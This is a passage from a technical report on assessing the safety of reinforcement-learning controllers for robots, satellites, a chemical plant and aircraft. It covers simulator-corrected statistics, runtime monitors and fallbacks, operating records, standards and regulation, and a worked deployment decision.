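A more practical approach is to estimate the simulator's average error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They pick test scenes at random, simulate all of them, and repeat a random subset on hardware. The estimate is

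average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes.

In an invented example, the inspection robot succeeds in 97 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes. Engineers repeat 50 of those scenes on hardware, where the robot succeeds in 92 percent, compared with 96 percent for the same scenes in simulation. Subtracting this 4-point difference from 97 percent gives a corrected estimate of 93 percent. The correction comes from *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining many predictions with a few reliable measurements. A bad simulator widens the confidence interval but does not make it invalid.

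Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If the two sets of scores vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this approach on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects. The policies learned mainly by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the same statistics apply to both. Each test combined 60 paired trials with hundreds or thousands of additional simulated ones.

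| Policy and task | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

A saving of 25 percent means that 60 hardware trials gave as narrow an interval as about 80 would have without simulation. The last two rows describe the same policy, robot and simulator. Without the hardest starting position, the simulator could no longer predict which trials would go badly, so a saving measured on one set of tests may not apply to another.

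The savings also depend on careful preparation. The team scanned the background, built a 3D model of each object from a photograph, and averaged 20 simulated attempts around each real starting position. The extra simulated objects came from an online library and only approximated the real ones, but the theorem requires both to come from the same distribution. *Beyond Binary Success* uses the same estimator and builds its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from images.

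These methods estimate average performance, and they save little when failures are rare. A real failure either has a failing simulated twin or it doesn't, so

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + P(hardware fails, simulation passes).

The probability of failure on hardware is at most the probability of failure in simulation plus the probability that hardware and simulation disagree. More simulation runs can make the estimate of the first term as precise as needed, but only paired hardware trials can limit the second. If hardware and simulation agree in all 60 paired trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the second term is 4.9 percent, the same limit that 60 hardware trials without a failure would place on the failure probability directly. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 hardware trials, which is enough to test the controller with little need for the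 simulator.

### Controllers in orbit and in a chemical plant

The operators gave the InnoCube policy little control over the satellite in orbit. They capped the wheels at 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third, compared with 16,400 in training, and also limited how fast the wheels could speed up. A separate program, the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's data with fixed limits, including a maximum rotation of 20 degrees a second. If the satellite exceeded a limit, the program would switch the policy off and leave the satellite idle.

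Before launch, the team measured sensor noise in a vacuum chamber and added it to the training simulator. They first tested the controller in orbit on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was in contact with the ground. They then retrained the policy to respect tighter limits and let it run unsupervised for up to 15 minutes at a time. The two main experiments in December included 13 turns, all of which settled within 1 degree, and the Safety Cage never intervened.

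The satellite's ordinary controller settled within 1 degree in only five of 13 similar turns, but its designers had tuned it for much looser requirements. Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference rather than a fair competitor. They also measured direction only by adding up gyroscope readings, so the results don't include errors from gyroscope drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) describes similar policies on a ground test bench with flight hardware. It attributes engineers' scepticism to the lack of any guarantee of stability, and recommends testing in flight in small steps.

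A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has by far the longest record among these cases. ENEOS Materials uses a policy from the automation company Yokogawa to control a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, gives an ENEOS Materials manager's account of how the policy took over:

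1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it.
2. They checked its actions against plant data and their own knowledge, and retrained it if they couldn't explain what it did.
3. For six months, the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and entered the settings they accepted by hand.
4. The policy then controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits.

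The plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in the company's production technology department, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced permanent adoption after about a year of tests, in which the companies observed "no problems" while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. According to Sakura, by 2026 the system had run for more than four years without "model-related problems".

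Neither the satellite team nor the two companies gave a failure probability. Boston Dynamics' closest figure for its commercial legged robot, Spot, is "hundreds of hours" between falls, but that figure describes the robot's earlier, model-based controller.

### Fusion reactors and a fighter jet

A *tokamak* holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) introduced a design in which a policy learns to command all of the machine's control coils. A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), reports that such policies still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional controllers, including lower accuracy and long training times. It also reports that experiments on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, confirmed improvements first achieved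 in simulation. Its abstract gives results for accuracy and training time but no failure probability.

According to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to a tokamak in San Diego, instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Human supervision of such a controller therefore offers little protection, and any fallback has to take over automatically.

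The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 fighter that can fly under the control of a learned policy. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how research teams in an American military programme prepared for flight, first with the flight software in simulation and then with the real hardware connected to a simulator. One team got a new kind of neural network into live autonomous flight within six months. The paper notes that the aircraft's tests did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents, so even a perfect flight record would be little evidence of how a policy would perform in combat.

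In September 2024, pilots also used the aircraft to test Guardrails, a safety filter that acts on the pilot's commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that Guardrails passed all 14 planned test points over several flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. Because a human was flying, the tests provide evidence only about the filter, not about a learned policy.

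### Monitors and fallback controllers

*Runtime assurance* means that a monitor hands control to a fallback controller before the system crosses a limit. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a test in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. A policy trained by reinforcement learning kept the aircraft level and on a course towards another aircraft, and the runtime assurance system had to override it with an evasive manoeuvre. The system's fallback controller uses cautious manoeuvres such as turning away from danger.

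With this arrangement, engineers can tolerate a less reliable policy, but the monitor and the fallback can fail too. Consider these probabilities:

- r: during a rollout, the learned policy heads for a failure.
- m: the monitor misses this or reacts too late.
- f: the fallback fails after taking over in time.
- a: the monitor raises a false alarm during a rollout.
- g: the fallback fails after a false alarm.

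If a rollout has at most one handover, the failure probability is

p = r[m + (1 − m)f] + ag.

Suppose the inspection robot's policy would cause a fall in 1 percent of rollouts, the monitor misses 5 percent of these cases, and the fallback fails in 10 percent of the cases the monitor detects. The monitor also raises a false alarm in 2 percent of rollouts, and the fallback then fails 1 percent of the time. The failure probability is 0.165 percent, about a sixth of the 1 percent without the monitor. A monitor that missed nothing would reduce it only to 0.12 percent, because most of the remaining risk comes from the fallback.

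Engineers have to measure f in the states where the fallback takes over. A fallback controller that walks reliably from a standing start may still fall if it takes over mid-stumble. An oily floor is hard for both the policy and the fallback, and it may also mislead a monitor that assumes normal friction. Multiplying average values for r, m and f would therefore underestimate the risk.

Switching takes time, so the monitor has to act early. Suppose the robot walks at 1.5 metres a second towards the edge of a loading dock, the switch takes 0.2 seconds, and the fallback slows the robot by 1.5 metres a second every second. The robot needs

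1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.05 metres

to stop. If a wet floor halves the braking, it needs 1.8 metres. A monitor set to switch at 1.1 metres works on dry floors and sends the robot over the edge on wet ones. Setting it to 1.8 metres everywhere is safer but interrupts the policy more often.

Limiting how strongly a controller can act gives a monitor more time to notice a problem. Based on the published figures for InnoCube, a wheel at the torque limit used in orbit can change the satellite's spin around its long axis by about 3.5 degrees per second each second, compared with nearly 12 at the full torque allowed in training. Since the control loop runs once a second, the lower limit leaves several chances to notice a problem before a satellite starting at rest reaches 20 degrees per second.

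InnoCube also has an unusually easy fallback. It can safely do nothing, unlike an aircraft or a robot halfway down a staircase, because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. At the chemical plant, the fallback is conventional control with operators who adjusted the valves by hand for years. This fallback is well tested, although the operators' skill may fade if they rarely have to take over.

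The Safety Cage never intervened during the experiments in orbit, which is encouraging for the policy but means that the experiments didn't test the cage. The X-62A pilots tested their filter much more directly by trying to defeat it. A factory could do the same by putting its robot into states where the monitor should act, then checking that the fallback takes over and the robot stays upright.

### Operating records as evidence

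An operating record includes the real floors, sensors and wear that a simulator may get wrong. Its main weakness is usually how little operation it covers. The table shows the 95 percent upper limits on the risk of failure that the reported records would support if there were no failures and the trials were independent. For records measured in hours, the limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of hours.

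| Record | 95 percent limit |
|---|---|
| Satellite: 13 turns settled within 1 degree | 21% of turns fail to settle |
| X-62A filter: 14 test points passed | 19% of test points fail |
| Distillation column: 840 hours without a takeover | One takeover every 12 days |
| Distillation column: four years without model-related problems | One problem every 16 months |

Even these limits are optimistic. The satellite made its 13 turns in two sessions, so a fault that varies from day to day had only two chances to appear. The aircraft's test points were not a random sample of flights, although tests designed to break the aircraft's limits are probably harder than ordinary flying. The first 840 hours at the chemical plant were all in winter. The later tests covered a full year of weather, which is much stronger evidence than the same number of hours in a few mild weeks. The four-year figure assumes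 continuous operation, but the plant had maintenance shutdowns.

The failure count also depends on what counts as a failure. Takeovers are easy to count, but someone has to judge whether a problem is "model-related", and in this case the people who judge work for the company that chose the system. If a sensor fails and the policy responds badly, one engineer might blame the sensor and another the policy. A deployment decision therefore requires a log of every alarm, takeover and shutdown, whatever the cause.

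Successful trials are also more likely to become public. A controller that needs a takeover once every 35 days on average has a 37 percent chance of running for 35 days without one. If ten plants tried such a controller, three or four could announce a month without a takeover, and the others might say nothing. This kind of luck can't explain the Yokkaichi record, because the chance of a full year without a takeover at that rate is about 1 in 30,000. But this assumes the companies' reports are complete, and no independent body has published the plant's logs.

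Supervision can make a policy look better than it is. During the six months of recommendations, operators entered only the settings they accepted, so six months without problems would have reflected the operators' judgment as well as the policy. Rejected recommendations and a monitor's interventions are better evidence of how the policy would behave alone. Interventions happen more often than failures, so engineers can estimate the intervention rate much sooner, and a rise in it may be the first sign that conditions have changed.

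Finally, the record has to come from the current version of the software. The satellite team retrained its policy between October and December, so the first successful test in orbit doesn't count towards the December version. Yokogawa says that the plant kept the same model after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, which makes its record easier to interpret. A fleet of legged robots gains experience faster, but its software may also change more often. If 500 robots each walked for four hours a day, they would cover 60,000 hours in a month. A month without a serious fall would support an upper limit of about one serious fall per 20,000 hours, but the count would restart if the manufacturer then released a retrained policy.

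## What standards ask for and what a certificate adds to a safety case

Before approving the inspection robot, an assessor needs to know that its failure rate is low, where a fall could hurt somebody, and what the factory will do when its floors change or the manufacturer sends a new control policy.

### Evidence beyond the failure rate

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described the evidence it expects for AI systems. Most of that evidence also applies to a factory robot.

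| Evidence | Example for the inspection robot |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Places where a fall could hurt somebody, and dangers other than falls |
| Operating domain | The floors, slopes, loads and lighting in which the robot may walk |
| Traceable requirements | A requirement for each hazard, and a test for each requirement |
| Training and simulator | The reward, the training conditions, and measured differences between simulator and robot |
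| Change control | A record of exactly which policy and software passed, and rules for retesting |
| Monitoring | Logs of falls, interventions and new conditions in service |

EASA suggests that regulators ask whether validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A random sample of 3,000 validation rollouts with 2 percent on wet floors covers mostly normal conditions, so engineers need targeted tests as well.

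EASA also stresses that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. In reinforcement learning, much of that data comes from the simulator. EASA proposes that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently checks all its output, but does need it if safety work relies on that output unchecked. By the same reasoning, if a certificate comes entirely from simulated rollouts, the simulator needs its own validation because it is part of the safety evidence.

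### Reinforcement learning in current standards and laws

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that use electronics and software. Its second edition (2010) doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Its software part lists artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults, and advises against it at the three highest of the standard's four safety levels. A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), gives guidance on AI in safety functions but no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional measures, and no known measures are enough for the third. A deep network trained by reinforcement learning probably belongs in the second class at best. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop, lists ISO 22440, another document on functional safety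 and AI, as a draft.

European aviation guidance has only recently begun to address reinforcement learning. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and EASA did not present it as definitive. Proposed regulations followed in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August, does address reinforcement learning but remains a proposal.

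Industry is writing its own aviation standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European working group, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate report in June 2027 on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324, which suggests that the standard won't fully cover reinforcement learning.

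The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is one of two EU laws that can apply to reinforcement learning without naming it. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. A policy that keeps learning in service fits that description if people's safety depends on it. Whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving is debatable. A walking policy may also fall outside the rule if a separate system keeps people safe.

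The AI Act defines AI more broadly, to cover systems that infer from their inputs how to produce decisions that affect physical surroundings, including a frozen policy. (The Commission's 2021 draft listed reinforcement learning by name.) The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as safety components of certain regulated products. Developers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. A certificate could help with the testing, and the requirement for a new assessment matches the rule that retraining voids a certificate.

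The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the AI Act and to EU aviation law. The final version postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A factory whose robot falls under both laws should check the amended text to see which duties apply.

None of these documents yet gives detailed, binding requirements for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, so teams have to build much of the safety argument themselves. Researchers have proposed methods for this.

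### AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues adapted an existing method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which covers supervised learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, and each one produces evidence and part of the safety argument:

1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and derive safety requirements for the learned controller.
2. Translate them into terms that the engineers who train the policy can use.
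3. Set requirements for the training data, and write plans for training and testing. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see.
4. Design the reward, train candidate policies, test them and choose one.
5. Verify that policy according to the separate team's plan.
6. Integrate it into the whole system, test again and log its errors.

The third stage changed most. A supervised network learns from a fixed dataset, whereas a reinforcement learning policy learns from data that a simulator generates as the policy acts, so the requirements apply to the simulator. It must reproduce the real dynamics, provide the same inputs as the deployed sensors and cover the operating environment. The training plan must also make the policy explore and return to important states.

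Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on the simulated delivery vehicle that did worse when it started near an obstacle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60 percent of runs, and could hit the obstacle in at most 10 percent. It reached the goal in 60.2 percent of the developers' 1,000 trials, so the developers handed it to the verification team.

The vehicle would not have passed the 60 percent success requirement if a certificate had been needed. It succeeded in 602 of 1,000 trials, so the lower limit on its success probability is only about 57.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. A vehicle with a true success probability of 59 percent would do at least this well in nearly a quarter of such tests. The developers needed about 626 successes to support the requirement. Near the obstacle, the vehicle collided in 7.6 percent of 250 trials. That rate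 is within the 10 percent limit, but the evidence is weak because the upper bound on the collision probability is about 11 percent.

The verification team also built a simplified model from 5,000 trials and ran a model checker on it, which gave a success rate of 60.4 percent, close to the rates in the random trials. The paper also shows how easily a requirement can be changed by mistake when it is written as a formula. It uses one code for a collision and another for reaching the goal, but the printed formulas swap them, so they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60 percent of runs. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results are for the right quantities, but the same mistake in a real test program could let a dangerous controller pass.

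The method worked in this example, because the separate team's targeted tests led to more work on the policy. Imrie and colleagues have not yet tested the hardest part. They assumed that the simulator captured the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and they described the deployment stage without carrying it out. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

### RLQP and RL-STPA

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), which came out of work funded by the US Army, presents another method. Its seven steps go from requirements through the simulator, reward, training and evaluation to approval and use. A team repeats the development steps for each algorithm it considers, and experience in use leads to new requirements.

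RLQP includes a hazard analysis called RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, describe in detail. It adapts *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control and not just as broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the inspection robot approaching a loading dock, the action might be braking:

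- The robot doesn't brake.
- It brakes where braking is dangerous, such as halfway down a staircase.
- It brakes too late.
- It stops braking too soon.

Ordinary STPA examines each part of the control system. A learned policy has no separate parts for planning or braking, so RL-STPA divides the mission into phases instead. Testers run the whole policy in each phase and vary conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays. They use the failures to set operating limits or change the training, then repeat the analysis.

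The demonstration used a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In the tests, it had to fly around a tree, with 20 rollouts in each condition.

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The tests clearly exposed a weakness in strong wind. They don't support the researchers' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres a second. After one failure in 20 rollouts, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability is 21.6 percent. Even without wind, the limit is 13.9 percent. The paper also reports that the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree without wind, which broke a stated safety constraint in a condition with "100 percent success". (The earlier slides say that it kept the minimum distance.)

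Calculating an overall failure probability from these results requires knowing how often each wind speed occurs. If 90 percent of flights had a wind of 2.25 metres per second or less, 8 percent had 4.5 and 2 percent had 9, the observed failure rates would give an overall probability of 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.45, or 1.3 percent. Hazard analysis helps engineers identify which conditions the operating distribution has to include.

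The researchers then designed extra training in wind and a larger penalty for flying too close. According to the slides, the wind training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 percent. The slides don't give the number of rollouts, and the later paper leaves the retraining results for future work. If each figure came from 20 rollouts, chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, but the new policy could still fail in a fifth of flights in that wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare cases and assumes an accurate simulator.

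### The certificate's place in the argument

A safety case for the inspection robot might make six claims:

1. The hazard analysis has found the important ways in which the robot could hurt somebody.
2. The robot stays within its operating domain.
3. The frozen policy falls in at most 2 percent of rollouts from the validation distribution.
4. That distribution matches conditions in the factory.
5. People are rarely within reach when the robot falls.
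6. The factory notices changes and retests the robot when necessary.

A certificate supports only the third claim. Ten times as many rollouts would allow a much lower limit in that claim but would not strengthen the other five. The fifth claim may matter most, because a barrier around the robot's route can prevent injuries even if the policy is mediocre.

The certificate is also easy to misread without its conditions. The team should state at least the following with it.

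| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | A fall, which a program detects when the body drops below 0.48 metres |
| Limit and confidence | At most 3.6% of one-minute rollouts, with 97.5% confidence |
| Sample | 100 new rollouts, no falls, none discarded, and the number of earlier policies that failed the test |
| Policy | The exact version of the network and the software around it |
| Operating distribution | The frequencies of floors, slopes, loads and faults |
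| Assumptions | Independent rollouts, correct detection of falls, and an accurate simulator if the team used one |
| Conditions that void it | Retraining, a new sensor or motor, different floors, or wear beyond the tested range |

An assessor can check most of these entries against records. The frequencies and the simulator's accuracy are harder to check, so they need separate evidence.

### A worked deployment decision

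Suppose the factory gains 2 units from each rollout and loses 100 each time the robot falls. If the robot falls with probability p per rollout, the average net gain per rollout is 2 − 100p, so the factory breaks even when p is 2 percent.

The 3.6 percent limit from 100 rollouts without a fall doesn't justify deployment. At that failure probability, the factory would lose about 1.6 units per rollout. The true probability could be far lower, so the sensible choice is to keep the fallback controller and continue testing. A limit of 2 percent at the same confidence requires

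n = ln(0.025)/ln(0.98) = 182.6,

or 183 rollouts without a fall. The extra 83 take less than an hour and a half and cost the factory at most 166 units in lost benefit, less than two falls would. Looking at the results after 100 rollouts doesn't make false approval more likely in this case, because the factory would not have approved the robot at that point whatever the results.

There is still the chance δ that the certificate is wrong. A crude way to include it is to assume that the robot always falls when the limit doesn't hold. The average cost per rollout is then at most

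100 × (0.975 × 0.02 + 0.025) = 4.45,

which is more than twice the benefit. Under this assumption, the factory would need about 338 clean rollouts, with δ reduced to 0.3 percent. But this is far too pessimistic, since a robot that always falls would never pass the test. It also treats δ as the probability that this particular certificate is wrong, which it isn't.

It is better to evaluate the whole approval rule before testing starts. A policy with a failure probability of 2.5 percent passes 183 rollouts about 1 percent of the time and then loses 0.5 units per rollout. At 5 percent it would lose 3 units per rollout, but its chance of passing is less than one in 10,000. Whatever the true failure probability, the chance of approval multiplied by the loss is at most 0.005 units per rollout. The risk from an unlucky sample is therefore small here, provided the validation conditions match those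 in service and the team doesn't keep submitting new policies until one passes.

Bayesian statistics can lead to a different decision. With a flat prior, the average failure probability after 100 clean rollouts is 1/102, or just under 1 percent. The expected cost is then about 1 unit, half the benefit, so the factory should deploy the robot straight away. This average already includes the possibility that the failure probability is above 3.6 percent, so δ does not need to be added separately.

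The two methods give different results because the certificate is based on the worst policy that could plausibly have passed, while the Bayesian average includes all possible policies, weighted by the prior. A company might reasonably rely on the average if a fall would only damage the robot, but the certificate's stricter rule is easier to defend if a fall could injure workers who gain nothing from the robot.

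### Failures per hour and integrity levels

At 60 one-minute rollouts an hour, a limit of 3.6 percent per rollout allows 2.2 falls an hour, and a limit of 2 percent allows 1.2. The four *safety integrity levels* in IEC 61508 set far lower limits on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The table gives the limits for functions that run continuously or are needed often, and how much failure-free testing would support each limit with 97.5 percent confidence.

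| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 42 years |
| 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 420 years |
| 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 4,200 years |
| 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 42,000 years |

If every fall counts as dangerous, even the 2 percent limit is 120,000 times too high for level 1. A thousand simulated robots could complete the 42 years in about 15 days, but the simulator would have to be accurate about events that happen less than once in 100,000 hours.

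Meeting the failure-rate limit still wouldn't give the policy an integrity level, because the limits apply to random hardware failures. IEC 61508 classifies software faults as systematic, since the same inputs trigger them every time, and requires particular development methods to prevent them. The comparison therefore shows how far apart the rates are but can't establish whether the robot complies.

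The factory can instead assign the integrity level to a separate safeguard, such as a system that stops the robot when someone comes near. The policy's certificate then helps limit how often people depend on that safeguard. If every fall endangered someone and the safeguard failed once in 1,000 falls, a robot that fell 1.2 times an hour would have an unprotected fall about every 830 hours. Halving the fall rate would double that interval if the safeguard worked equally well in the remaining falls.

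### False assurance

One objection to putting a number in a safety case is that people trust it too much. A manager who reads "at most 2 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence" may forget that it applies only to one simulator and one list of hazards. Similarly, someone who sees only the drone's "100 percent" may trust it too much, because it came from just 20 rollouts. A team may also concentrate on lowering the number, since running more simulated rollouts is easier than finding a hazard nobody has thought of.

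A factory that deploys its robot without estimating the failure probability still accepts some failure rate, but doesn't know which. The break-even point in the worked decision is 2 percent even if nobody calculates it. An estimate also makes mistakes easier to notice. If a certificate puts the failure probability at 2 percent or less, and the robot falls 15 times in its first 300 rollouts in service, engineers would know that something in the certificate was probably wrong, because a failure probability that low would produce a result at least that bad at most about once in 800 such sets of rollouts. The same record would be much harder to compare with a report that only called the robot "sufficiently safe".

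This reply is convincing for uncertainty from a limited number of tests. It is less convincing for errors in the simulator or the list of hazards, because the certificate has no figure for them and its precision can make them seem unimportant. An assessor could ask for a second figure that allows for some of these errors. For example, if up to 5 percent of service rollouts might occur in conditions that validation didn't cover, the worst-case limit rises from 2 to 7 percent, and the robot no longer meets the factory's break-even requirement.
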